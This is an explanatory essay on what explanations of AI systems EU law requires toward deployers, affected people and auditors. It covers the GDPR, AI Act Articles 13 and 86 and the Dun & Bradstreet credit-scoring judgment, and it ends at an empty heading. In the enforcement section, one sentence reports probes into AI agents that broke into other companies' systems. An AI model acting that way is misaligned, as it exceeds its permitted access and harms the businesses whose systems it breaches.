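# What kinds of explanation of an AI system satisfy transparency duties to deployers, affected people and auditors

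## Who is owed an explanation, and at what level of detail

An explanation of an AI system is an account of what the system does, why it does it or how it works, given to someone who has to act on that information. Two European laws require such explanations in certain situations. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, covers personal data and the automated decisions that organisations base on them. The AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose.

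Neither law settles how detailed an explanation has to be, and machine learning systems can be explained at different levels of detail. In *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019), the philosopher Carlos Zednik traces the difficulty of explaining these systems to how developers build them. Developers pick the architecture and the training data, but the training process sets the parameters, the numbers that determine how an input becomes an output. A developer can read all of these numbers and still be unable to predict what changing one would do.

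### The parties to a credit decision

A bank might buy a credit-scoring model from a software company. The model estimates an applicant's risk of default from their income, age, debts and payment record, and a bank employee uses that score when deciding whether to grant the loan. Credit scoring is a high-risk use under the AI Act. That category is limited to AI systems for the uses listed in Annex III, which also include recruitment, and AI that serves as a safety component of a regulated product.

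The software company is the provider, which the European Commission's *Article 3* page defines as whoever develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The bank is the deployer, because it uses the system under its own authority. A bank that builds its own scoring model is both. Article 13 of the Act requires the provider to give the bank instructions for use and a system transparent enough for the bank to interpret its output. The GDPR makes the bank one of those who must explain, because the bank decides what happens to the applicant's data, but it entitles the bank to no further explanation.

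The applicant is the affected person, a term the Act uses but doesn't define. Under *Article 86*, an applicant can obtain from the bank "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the applicant must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The GDPR also gives the applicant a right to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. According to the guide *EU AI Act Article 86*, the GDPR's rule on automated decisions covers those taken solely by automated means, while Article 86 also covers decisions that a person takes based on the system's output. If an employee considers each refusal, the bank may therefore fall outside the GDPR's rule but still be covered by Article 86.

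An auditor is anyone outside the development team who checks claims about a system, such as a consultancy that the bank hires or a conformity assessment body, which tests and certifies products for others. Neither law gives a private auditor a general right to an explanation, so the consultancy sees only what its contract allows. Conformity assessment bodies have a legal role only for some systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, lists AI in regulated products and biometric systems as the kinds of system for which these bodies can seek designation. Credit scoring is not on the list, and its providers assess their own conformity.

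The last party is the supervisor, a public authority that can legally demand information and impose penalties. Under the GDPR, this is the data protection authority, which can order the bank to hand over any information it needs for its tasks. Under the AI Act, it is usually a national market surveillance authority, which can demand the system's documentation. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models, such as large language models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. It also supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. If the bank bought an assistant built this way, the AI Office would usually supervise the maker, and the national authority would supervise the bank.

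### When the duties apply

Much of this is not yet binding. The 2026 amendment, called the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date for Annex III systems such as credit scoring from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The legislators explained in the recitals that technical standards and national arrangements for supervision and conformity assessment were late. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, published after the amendment, reports that only a limited number of member states had by then notified the Commission of a single point of contact for the Act.

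No harmonised standard yet specifies how much a provider must explain to a deployer such as a bank. A harmonised standard is a European technical standard that gives those who follow it a presumption of legal conformity once the EU's Official Journal cites it. The Commission asked the European standards bodies for such standards in May 2023. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, records that the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had since published one standard, on quality management.

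A transitional rule may matter as much as the new dates, because the high-risk rules apply to a system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that installs a scoring model in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design could run it for years without these duties. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same.

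It is less clear whether Article 86 applies yet. The amendment postponed the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so read literally, the affected person's right has applied since 2 August 2026. But the right covers high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in the postponed part. An applicant refused a loan today could argue that Article 86 already applies, but would be safer relying on the GDPR.

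Supervision of general-purpose models is further along. Their providers have had duties since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the AI Office can request information and documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require corrective measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the first formal investigations, of OpenAI and Anthropic, could open as early as December 2026. They would concern AI agents that broke into other companies' systems.

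### Three levels of explanation

The software company could explain its scoring model to the bank at three levels of detail.

A system-level explanation describes the model's purpose, data, design, measured performance and limits, but does not explain any single score. In it, a company might report that it built the model for consumer loans, trained it on ten years of repayment records, and found it less accurate for people with short credit histories.

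An input-output explanation shows how an output depends on the inputs, without describing the steps in between. One form, feature attribution, gives each input a number for its contribution to the score. A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the inputs that would have changed the result, such as €300 more in monthly income. Many of these methods rely on approximation. LIME, a common one, fits a simple linear formula to the model's behaviour around one case and uses it to estimate the importance of each input. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, in *Justifiability and AI*, note the criticism that such approximations only rationalise a decision after the fact. Some methods do use the model's internals. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which Zednik discusses, works backwards through a neural network, layer by layer, to assign each input a share of responsibility for the output. The resulting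 explanation still concerns only the inputs, so it belongs at this level too.

A mechanistic explanation identifies the internal components and steps that cause an output. Zednik imagines a scoring model that has learned to combine its inputs into something like character traits. It classes a former victim of a Ponzi scheme as foolhardy and therefore risky. A mechanistic explanation would identify that learned category and show its effect on the score. Researchers establish such effects by changing the model's internal components and observing the output. Zednik describes a study by Bau and colleagues of a network that generated pictures of churches and their surroundings. The researchers located the units associated with trees and switched them off, and the trees disappeared from the pictures without loss of image quality.

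Rabiza, in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, divides the search for a mechanism into steps that biologists also use. Decomposition divides the system's behaviour into sub-functions, localisation assigns each sub-function to a component, and an optional recomposition step combines the components into a model of the whole. Each component has parts of its own, so the analysis has to stop somewhere, and Rabiza argues that where it stops depends on practical considerations and the interests of those who want the explanation. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, go further and reject the assumption that a network has one true decomposition. A duty to "explain the mechanism" would therefore not specify how much detail to give.

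It would also be hard to fulfil. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that a mechanism researchers have found may be only one of several that jointly produce a behaviour. Most methods for finding circuits, which are groups of components that carry out a computation together, explain a single token (a word or part of a word) rather than a long answer.

Language models seem to offer a fourth possibility, since one can ask them for an explanation. A self-explanation consists of the reasons a language model writes for its answer, including its chain of thought, the reasoning text it produces on the way to that answer. It can concern any of the three levels. A model may write that it was built to assess loans, that the applicant's income was too low, or that it first added up the debts and then compared them with the income. Unlike other explanations, these statements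 are outputs of the very system that needs explaining. Like a witness's testimony, they may be accurate, but somebody has to check them against other evidence. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that, for agents that carry out tasks in many steps, a reconstruction of the inputs, the tools the agent called, who approved what and the outcome is more likely to satisfy the GDPR and the AI Act than a chain of thought.

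### Marr's levels and Zednik's proposal

A single system can be explained at several levels. In 1982 David Marr, who studied human and animal vision, distinguished three for any system that processes information. The computational level covers what the system computes and why that is the appropriate thing to compute. The algorithmic level covers the representations and steps it uses, and the implementational level covers the physical parts that carry them out. One of Marr's examples was a supermarket cash register. It computes by addition because a bill should not depend on the order in which the goods are rung up. Its algorithm may add decimal digits from right to left, carrying where necessary, and either cogwheels or transistors can carry out those steps.

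Zednik applies this scheme to the people around an AI system in a 2021 paper in *Philosophy & Technology*. The paper uses the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition of opacity, which says that a system is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". Zednik takes these to be the things a person could cite to explain what the system did. Opacity is therefore relative to a person, and people in different roles lack different knowledge. Zednik's example is a loan assessment system.

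| Marr's level | Question | Who asks it, for Zednik | What an answer contains in the loan example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational | What? | The teller who enters the data | Which risk score results from which inputs |
| Computational | Why? | The credit officer, the applicant, the examiner | The real-world pattern behind the score, such as low income going with default |
| Algorithmic | How? | Software developers | The learned categories and steps between input and score |
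| Implementational | Where? | Hardware engineers, occasionally others | The chips, or the country, in which the processing happens |

Answering a what-question about a system means specifying *f*, the function from its input states to its output states. Answering a why-question means showing which *f′* that function follows, where *f′* is a pattern in the world that connects the things those states stand for. Zednik illustrates this with a well-known and probably apocryphal story about a network that learned to tell enemy tanks from friendly ones in photographs. The friendly tanks had all been photographed in sunshine and the enemy tanks under cloud, so the network sorted the photographs correctly by following the weather. For Zednik, then, applicants and examiners gain more from examining the environment in which the system learned and operates than from examining the system's internals.

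Marr's levels do not correspond exactly to the three levels of explanation. System-level documentation answers what- and why-questions about the model in general, an input-output explanation answers them for a particular case, and a mechanistic explanation mostly answers how-questions. Sources disagree about which of Marr's levels mechanistic methods belong to. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) assigns mechanistic interpretability to the implementational level because it shows how weights and activations realise a function. Zednik places such methods mainly at the algorithmic level and reserves where-questions for the hardware.

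The more serious objection is to the pairing of people with questions. Zednik has examiners asking why in the main discussion and how in the conclusion, and both seem right. An examiner who suspects discrimination against people born abroad first needs to know whether the score varies with place of birth. If place of birth is not among the inputs, the examiner may then have to find out whether the model reconstructs it from other data, which is a question about the model's internal steps.

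Kästner and Crook make a similar point in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* about the people who oversee a system in use. Their example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When researchers stuck a paper label with the word "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. A heatmap would have correctly highlighted the label but not explained why it outweighed the fruit. Researchers found the explanation inside the model, in units that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. An overseer who knew this could foresee the same failure in other images. Kästner and Crook rest part of their case on the 2021 draft of the AI Act, which required overseers to "fully understand" a high-risk system's capacities and limitations. The adopted text requires only a proper understanding of the relevant ones. A credit officer probably does not need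 to know about internal units to meet that standard. The officer does need both an input-output explanation, to see what drove one applicant's score, and system-level documentation, to know that scores for people with short credit histories are less reliable.

*Reasons, Values, Stakeholders* (2021) objects to Zednik on different grounds, arguing that matching methods to what each group wants to know leaves out social and normative values. An applicant who learns that a low income led to the refusal may then ask whether a bank should weigh income that way, and describing the system at any level will not settle that. There is also a scientific reason not to rely on one level. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) recommends using evidence from adjacent levels to test whether a proposed explanation is sufficient.

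Zednik is still right that different questions call for different levels of explanation. But the level depends on the recipient's task, and a single recipient often has several tasks.

### Faithfulness, intelligibility and sufficiency

An explanation at the right level of detail can still be a bad one, so three conditions apply to every case in the following sections. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the system does. Intelligibility is how well the intended recipient can understand it. Sufficiency is whether it lets the recipient do what the duty is meant to enable, such as contest a decision, oversee a system or verify a claim.

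Suppose the bank writes to a refused applicant that its model weighs income, debts and payment history, and that their score fell below the threshold. The letter is faithful and intelligible but insufficient. The applicant cannot tell which of the three factors counted against them, or whether the bank has wrongly recorded an unpaid bill, so they have nothing to contest.

An explanation can fail just as completely by being unintelligible. For any neural network *f* and any input *x*, one can write down every arithmetic operation that produces the output *y*. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls this the "straightforward explanation" and notes that it amounts to a formal proof that *f(x) = y*. It is perfectly faithful, but a human reader learns almost nothing from it. Intelligibility also depends on who the reader is. The Montreal AI Ethics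 Institute, in a summary of work by Yishan Zhou and David Danks, warns that highly technical explanations exclude people who cannot follow them, often the people most affected. Zednik accepts that in such cases an expert witness can understand the explanation on the applicant's behalf and testify in court.

A failure of faithfulness is the hardest to notice. If the letter gives a short credit history as the reason but the score actually depended on the applicant's postcode, the applicant could understand the letter, wait two years to build a longer history, apply again and be refused again. Nothing in the letter would reveal the error. Applicants lack the access needed to find it, which is at least black-box access (querying the model and comparing its answers) and perhaps white-box access (which extends to the model's weights and internal activity).

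## What a refused customer must be told: the Dun &amp; Bradstreet judgment

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, known in the case as CK, a contract costing €10 a month. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which sells such assessments to businesses. CK wanted to know how the company had arrived at its result, and the dispute reached the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), decided on 27 February, the CJEU held that the GDPR gives people in CK's position "a genuine right to an explanation", and described what that explanation must achieve.

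### A good score and a refusal

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The company challenged the order in court, arguing that a trade secret entitled it to disclose nothing more. It had already told CK that certain socio-demographic data about her had received "equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that CK could not tell from this how her score had been produced. The decision became final, but the company disclosed nothing further. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the decision, considered that the company had done enough. CK challenged the city before the Administrative Court of Vienna, which referred questions to the CJEU in 2022 to determine exactly what the company had to disclose.

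The information also seemed wrong. The score the company disclosed to CK showed very good credit standing, but the refusal was based on an assessment that she could not pay €10 a month.

"Equal weighting" did not help CK resolve the contradiction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the company gave her 80 points for her age, 70 for her address and 90 for her sex. Equal weights give a score of (80 + 70 + 90) / 3 = 80. If the operator received a score of 30, the company must have used other weights, other data or another procedure. CK could not do this calculation because she had neither the points nor, apparently, the profile that the operator had seen.

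The Vienna court appointed an expert, who concluded that the company had to disclose at least:

- the personal data it had processed to form each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value it had assigned to CK for each factor
- the exact intervals within which different data receive the same value

The intervals show which errors would change the score. If everyone aged 30 to 39 receives the same value for age, a one-year error in CK's date of birth changes her score only if it moves her into a different range.

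With this information CK could have recalculated her score, but a match would have proved little. If a score *s* is the weighted sum *w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃*, and CK knows only her own three values and her own *s*, infinitely many sets of weights satisfy the equation, so a company could pick a convenient set afterwards. The expert therefore wanted CK to receive a list of the scores the company had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and the six months after hers. If the list also shows the other customers' values for each factor, a formula invented for one customer is unlikely to fit hundreds of others.

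The Vienna court agreed that CK needed all of this to check the company's account. It argued that the right would be useless without a way to check, because any company could supply false information.

### When a score counts as a decision

The GDPR places its duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. Article 22 generally prohibits decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It makes exceptions when the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the significance and likely consequences of the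 processing.

On 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21 about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the CJEU rejected the argument that a credit agency only supplies a number and the bank or phone operator takes the decision. According to the German consumer federation vzbv (2026), the court held that a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if it decisively determines whether a contract comes about. The CJEU had suspended CK's case to wait for this judgment. The judgment meant that CK could demand an explanation from the company that had calculated the score and knew how the calculation worked.

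### What the explanation must contain

The CJEU began by comparing the wording across translations. "Meaningful" information is "useful" in the Dutch text, "relevant" in the Romanian and "important" in the Spanish, while the English and German words can mean both intelligible and valuable. The judges decided that all these meanings apply together. For "logic" they looked to the Czech and Polish versions, whose words translate as "procedure" and "principles". In paragraph 58 they combined these readings and concluded that the person has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using their data to obtain a specific result, such as a credit profile.

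The judges derived the standard of intelligibility from Article 12 of the GDPR, which requires information to be concise, plain and accessible. In paragraph 59 they concluded that a company cannot meet this standard merely by handing over a complex formula or by describing every step of the process in detail. A complete list of a neural network's arithmetic operations would therefore not be an adequate answer to a customer. *The explanation dialogues*, a 2025 study of legal experts' expectations, similarly treats comprehensibility as a condition for an explanation to be legally valid and for people to exercise their other rights.

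Under paragraph 61, complexity does not excuse a controller from explaining its processing, so a company that scores people with a large neural network owes them no less of an explanation than one that uses a table of points. The person must be able to understand which of their data the company used. The CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) adds "and how they have been used". The press release is not binding, but the addition fits paragraph 58, since a list of data categories would hardly describe a procedure.

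In paragraph 62, the judges suggested that the Vienna court could find it "sufficiently transparent and intelligible" to tell CK to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. This would be a counterfactual explanation. The judges left the finding to the Vienna court, and they did not say that such information would always be enough to contest a decision.

In paragraph 55, the judges named the main purpose of the right as enabling people to express their view and contest the decision, so whether an explanation is sufficient depends on whether it helps them do that. A counterfactual sometimes does this well. If CK learned that the company would have rated her creditworthy at a different address, she could object that her address says nothing about her own ability to pay. If she learned that she needed €300 more in monthly income, she would know what to change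 before applying again, but not whether the refusal was correct. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) separates "Why this decision?" from "Was it correct?" and argues that research on algorithmic accountability has confused the two questions. Laypeople may also struggle to use such information. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) cites work by Grote and Paulo, who argue that interpreting algorithmic explanations correctly takes statistical literacy and knowledge of the field.

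The court addressed the contradictory scores separately. If the company had withheld the profile it made for the phone operator, CK could obtain it through the general right of access to her data. Under paragraph 65, the company would also have to explain how it reached that result and why the result differed from the one based on equal weighting.

### Trade secrets

Austrian law excluded, as a rule, any access to personal data that would compromise a business or trade secret. The CJEU held in paragraph 75 that the GDPR does not allow such a rule, because a member state cannot settle in advance a question that authorities and courts must weigh case by case.

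A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or personal data about other people, can no longer decide on its own to withhold that information. It must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which balances the interests and decides whether the customer may see all or part of it. The authority or court can therefore still keep a secret formula from CK.

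### Who checks that the explanation is true

The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal requirement, so an explanation that describes some other procedure breaches the GDPR. The judges were much less clear about who has to find out whether an explanation is faithful.

The Vienna court had asked whether information is "meaningful" only if the person can determine from it whether it is accurate. The CJEU answered this question and two others together with the formula about procedure and principles, and did not say that the customer must be able to verify the explanation. It noted that people can check the accuracy of their input data through the general right of access, but correct inputs do not show that the company described its calculation correctly. The judgment therefore neither requires nor rules out the expert's list of other people's scores.

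The part on trade secrets has a similar gap. The Vienna court had asked whether an authority or court should examine both the claim of secrecy and the accuracy of the company's information. The judges' answer mentioned only the balancing of interests. An official who receives a formula for that purpose may well notice that it contradicts the letter to the customer, but the ruling contains no express duty to compare them. The company also has to submit the formula only if it claims that the explanation would reveal protected information, so a company that sends a short, plausible and false explanation without claiming secrecy does not have to submit anything under this rule.

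Data protection authorities can demand all the information they need, but they need a reason to investigate. CK could give them a reason because she had two results that contradicted each other, whereas most refused customers will see only one result.

Requiring two documents could reconcile the judgment with the expert's proposal. The customer would receive a plain explanation, and an authority or a court's expert would receive the formula, the values and the comparison scores. Paragraph 59 does not rule this out, since it rejects a formula only as the whole explanation. But no paragraph requires it, and national courts may well differ.

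Shortcomings in the methods companies use to generate explanations make checking more important. *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) derived requirements from several areas of European and German law, including data protection and product liability. It found that each area needs explanations with different properties and that existing methods don't fully meet any area's requirements, above all on correctness and on stating how certain an explanation is. According to the SmarterArticles blog article *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), a 2026 systematic review by Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber found that most of the academic literature meant to connect law with explainable AI fails to do so.

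In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026), a legal expert grouped the AI Act's requirements by whom they address and what must be explained. The team then translated them into demands on a method's faithfulness, robustness and complexity, and marked each as mandatory, desirable or unspecified. A court has to make the same kind of translation when it applies the CJEU's "actually applied" standard to an approximate method, and the CJEU did not say how close the approximation must be.

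### The German SCHUFA cases

Two months after the ruling, a German regional court held in LG Bayreuth (2025) that a credit agency must explain which inputs affect a score, how, and with what weight. General statements about the basis of the calculation were not enough, and trade secrecy was no defence.

The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, took a more restrictive view on 21 October 2026. Four people had sued SCHUFA for more information about their scores. *SCHUFA-Auskunft* (Schebitz, 2026) reports that SCHUFA had already sent them tables with their scores, rating levels and estimated probabilities of payment, together with the types of data it had used and the default risk it associated with each type. The claimants wanted to see the method behind the tables. The appeal court in Dresden had largely sided with them, but the Federal Court partly overturned its judgments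 and sent the cases back.

The lawyer Hubrig (2026) explains in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* that people can now demand details of the calculation and weighting only after a score has had consequences for a contract. Under the Federal Court's ruling, if SCHUFA transmits a score and a company refuses a contract immediately afterwards, courts will presume that the score was the reason, so customers don't need access to a bank's internal files to prove the link.

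Hubrig objects that this reduces the right of access to a tool for limiting damage after the event. The GDPR's wording partly supports the Federal Court, because it ties the duty to explain to automated decisions, and a score that nobody has relied on is hard to call a decision. But the regulation requires this information "at least in those cases", which may allow a wider duty. The restriction affects people who want to check a score before they apply for a loan or a flat, when correcting an error would help them most. It would change nothing for CK, because the operator had already refused her.

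### Two more rights to an explanation

Two other EU laws also give refused customers a right to an explanation. They apply in different situations and bind different organisations.

| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | AI Act, Article 86 | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | A decision with serious effects rests solely on automated processing, or decisively on a score | A deployer bases a decision with serious effects on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except critical infrastructure | A lender's creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data |
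| Who must explain | The controller, including a credit agency | The deployer | The lender |
| What they must explain | The procedure and principles actually applied | The AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision | The logic and risks of the processing, and its significance and effects on the decision |

Under its third paragraph, Article 86 applies only to the extent that EU law does not already provide the same right elsewhere. A broader CJEU reading of the GDPR therefore leaves less for Article 86 to cover. The SCHUFA ruling had already narrowed its scope, because the GDPR still applies when a bank employee simply follows the score. That leaves mainly decisions in which a person gives the system's output some but not decisive weight. *Déjà vu?*, a comparison of the two provisions, still concludes that Article 86 adds protection. For instance, an applicant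 could use it to learn that an employee had seen the score but had refused the loan for another reason.

Article 86 contains no equivalent of "actually applied", but it does use the word "meaningful". A court could reasonably give that word the same meaning as in the GDPR, though none has done so yet.

The Consumer Credit Directive, Directive 2023/2225, has applied since 20 November 2026. Łukasz Górski (2026) points out in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* that the directive's threshold is lower than the GDPR's, because automated processing need only play some part in the assessment. The consumer can demand human intervention, a clear and comprehensible explanation, a chance to respond, and a review by the creditor itself of both the assessment and the decision.

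Górski goes slightly too far in concluding that the directive already provides the right and so Article 86 never applies to credit scoring. The directive concerns the assessment of creditworthiness, and a bank may refuse a loan for unrelated reasons. The words "to the extent" suggest that Article 86 can still cover those refusals. Article 86 may also matter for contracts outside the directive. An ordinary phone contract like CK's is probably not a credit agreement, so she would have to rely on the GDPR or, if an employee had made a real decision, on Article 86.

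Both newer rights bind the organisation that deals with the customer, which may have bought the score from someone else. Piernot warns in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that whoever must explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so. A bank in that position can only pass on what its supplier has told it, so the customer receives an explanation that the bank has not checked.

### Explanation or justification

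Górski thinks all three rights miss their purpose if companies answer them with technical explanations. He borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, which is how somebody arrived at a conclusion, and the context of justification, which is the reasons that support it. People expect a judge to give reasons based on the facts and the law, not to report which neurons fired while they were considering the case. A bank that uses a credit score is like a judge who has heard an expert witness, and a judge cannot justify a ruling merely by saying that the expert decided it. Górski wants the bank to present the facts of the case, the relevant legal and contractual rules, and an argument that leads from them to the refusal. He regards technical explanations without such a justification as "regulatory fiction".

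Górski's evidence is mostly about whether people can understand explanations. He cites studies in which lawyers were shown texts with the fragments most relevant to a model's output highlighted, and were unsure what to make of them. He also shows how averages can mislead. Income may carry half of the total weight in a model on average, while credit history decides a particular applicant's case. The studies of lawyers support the CJEU's rejection of bare formulas, but they are weaker evidence of how well a credit applicant would understand a sentence about income. *An Uninterpretable Right* is more pessimistic, arguing that legal and machine reasoning are so different that explanation rights mislead people.

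The main difficulty with Górski's proposal is that a justification can be convincing without reflecting how the decision was made. Dun & Bradstreet could have written that people with CK's payment history default more often, and cited the operator's terms of business. CK might have found this reasonable even if her score had depended on her address. The comparison with judges is also incomplete. Judges' written reasons deserve trust because an appeal court can overturn a judgment that those reasons do not support, whereas the directive sends a refused borrower back to the same lender.

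Górski accepts that technical methods can help uncover how a model works, provided a person then turns the results into something the customer can use. On that reading, paragraph 58 would require a justification to build on a faithful explanation. The customer would also learn why a company considers a factor relevant, which the CJEU did not clearly require. Under the European data protection authorities' guidelines, which Górski quotes, companies should already explain part of this, including why the categories of data are pertinent.

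Testing a decision may be a better way to contest it. *Beyond Explanation* proposes a right for affected people to submit changed inputs, see whether the outcome changes, and use the results as evidence in an appeal, without the company having to disclose the model's internals. CK could have entered a different address and compared the results. Unlike a judge's mind, a scoring model can be tested this way, and the test does not depend on the company's account of its reasons. But the test has to run on the system that made the decision. Dun & Bradstreet apparently had one result for CK and another for the phone operator, and a test of the calculation behind the first would have shown her that her credit was very good.

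## What Article 13 of the AI Act requires a deployer to be told

A bank that buys its scoring model can tell a refused applicant little more than the supplier has told it. Article 13 of the AI Act governs what the supplier must tell the bank. The European Commission's *Article 13* page reproduces the text as of July 2026.

### A design duty and an instruction sheet

Paragraph 1 requires the provider to build the system so that its operation is "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Because the duty applies to the design, a provider can't meet it by writing a good manual for a system whose output nobody can interpret. To be sufficient, the type and degree of transparency must suit the obligations that the provider and deployer have under Section 3 of the same chapter. For the bank, those are mainly in Article 26.

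Article 13(2) requires the provider to supply instructions for use that are "concise, complete, correct and clear", and also comprehensible to deployers. "Correct" requires faithfulness, and "comprehensible" requires intelligibility to the deployer. In lending, the deployer is the bank rather than the credit officer, and the bank's risk department may understand a statistical table that the officer who meets the applicant does not. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes the same gap in hospitals, where the Act regulates the provider and the deployer but hardly mentions the clinician who uses the system.

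Paragraph 3 lists the minimum contents of the instructions. Most items cover the system as a whole, including its purpose, tested accuracy, foreseeable risks, hardware needs and maintenance. Three items relate to explaining its outputs.

| Item | What the provider must describe | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 3(b)(iv) | The system's technical ability to supply information that helps explain its output | "where applicable" |
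| 3(b)(vii) | Information that lets deployers interpret the output and use it properly | "where applicable" |
| 3(d) | The human oversight measures under Article 14, including technical measures that help deployers interpret outputs | None |

The more natural reading of "where applicable" in item (b)(iv) is that the item covers only systems with an explanation function, so a software company that built none would have nothing to describe. The item could also apply whenever a deployer needs an explanation to use the output properly. The list gives this second reading some support, because it uses "if any" for changes planned in advance, and the drafters could have repeated those words in (b)(iv) had they meant the same thing. But they also wrote "when appropriate" and "where relevant" elsewhere in the list, so the drafting is probably too uneven for the difference in wording to matter much.

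The same argument fails for (b)(vii), because paragraph 1 unconditionally requires every high-risk system to have an output that deployers can interpret, and a condition in the list can't remove that duty. Item 3(d) is also unconditional, but it covers only the measures "put in place". Any duty to build an explanation function must therefore come from paragraph 1 or from Article 14, on human oversight.

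### What the bank must do with the information

Article 26 requires the bank to use the system according to the instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Where the bank controls the input data, it must make sure the data are relevant and representative for the system's purpose. It must also keep logs and tell applicants that a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them. If it identifies a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

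System-level information is enough for most of these tasks. The bank needs the provider's specifications to judge whether its input data are suitable, and it needs to know what accuracy to expect so that it can notice if the model is getting worse. Oversight is the likely exception, since an officer who may overrule a score needs some grounds for doubting it.

Article 13(1) measures transparency by the obligations in Section 3 of Chapter III. These don't include the bank's duty to explain a decision to the applicant, which is in Article 86, in Chapter IX. On a literal reading, a system could therefore be transparent enough under Article 13 and still leave the bank unable to give the applicant a meaningful explanation.

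Article 11 requires the provider to draw up technical documentation before it sells the system. Under Annex IV, this must cover the general logic of the system and its algorithms, the key design choices with the reasons and assumptions behind them, what the system is designed to optimise, and the relevance of its parameters. A market surveillance authority can demand this file, but the Act doesn't entitle the bank to a copy. If the company had tuned its model to minimise the lender's losses rather than to classify as many applicants as possible correctly, it would have to record that choice in the file, but it would include it in the instructions only if it considered it necessary for interpreting the score.

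The file also contains the instructions for use, so an authority can compare what the provider told its customers with its records of the design and tests. This would expose an overstated accuracy figure but not the reason an applicant received a particular score, because Annex IV, too, requires information about the system in general.

### An instruction sheet for the bank

The company's sheet might contain the following entries, with invented figures.

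| Subject | What the sheet could contain | What the bank would still not know |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Estimates default risk on consumer loans up to €50,000; unsuitable for mortgages | Whether income deserves the weight that the model gives it |
| Accuracy | In tests, 12 of 100 applicants with scores below 40 defaulted within two years, against 2 of 100 with scores above 70 | Why this applicant scored 38 |
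| Groups | Errors are twice as frequent for credit histories under two years | Whether the model has misjudged this particular applicant |
| Input data | Income, debts, age and five years of payment records | How far each input counted in this case |
| Explanation function | None, or a display of the three inputs that lowered the score most | How faithful the display is |
| Interpretation | Scores from 40 to 50 are uncertain and need a manual check | What made a given case uncertain |

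With this sheet, the officer can partly interpret a score of 38. About 88 of every 100 applicants with scores below 40 would have repaid, so a low score is a warning but doesn't prove that the applicant will default. The officer can't tell whether the applicant would have scored 55 without an old unpaid bill, or whether the bill was recorded by mistake and changed the outcome. If the bank also falls under the GDPR's rule on automated decisions, the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment obliges it to explain the procedure "actually applied" to the applicant's data. The sheet wouldn't give the bank enough information to do that, so it would have to secure the rest in its contract with the supplier.

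A display of the three most damaging inputs would help, but Article 13 is weakest on this kind of function. The provider must report the accuracy of the scores and the metrics it used, while nothing in the list expressly requires a figure for the accuracy of the explanations. The instructions must be correct, so a provider who described an unreliable display as reliable would breach that requirement, but one who merely stated that the display exists might not.

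The sheet can also affect whether the Act's high-risk rules apply. In May 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. According to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, the decisive factor is the intended purpose, as the provider defines it in the instructions, promotional materials and technical documentation. A provider therefore has a reason to describe the purpose narrowly to avoid the high-risk rules, whether or not that helps inform the bank.

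### Must the provider explain single outputs?

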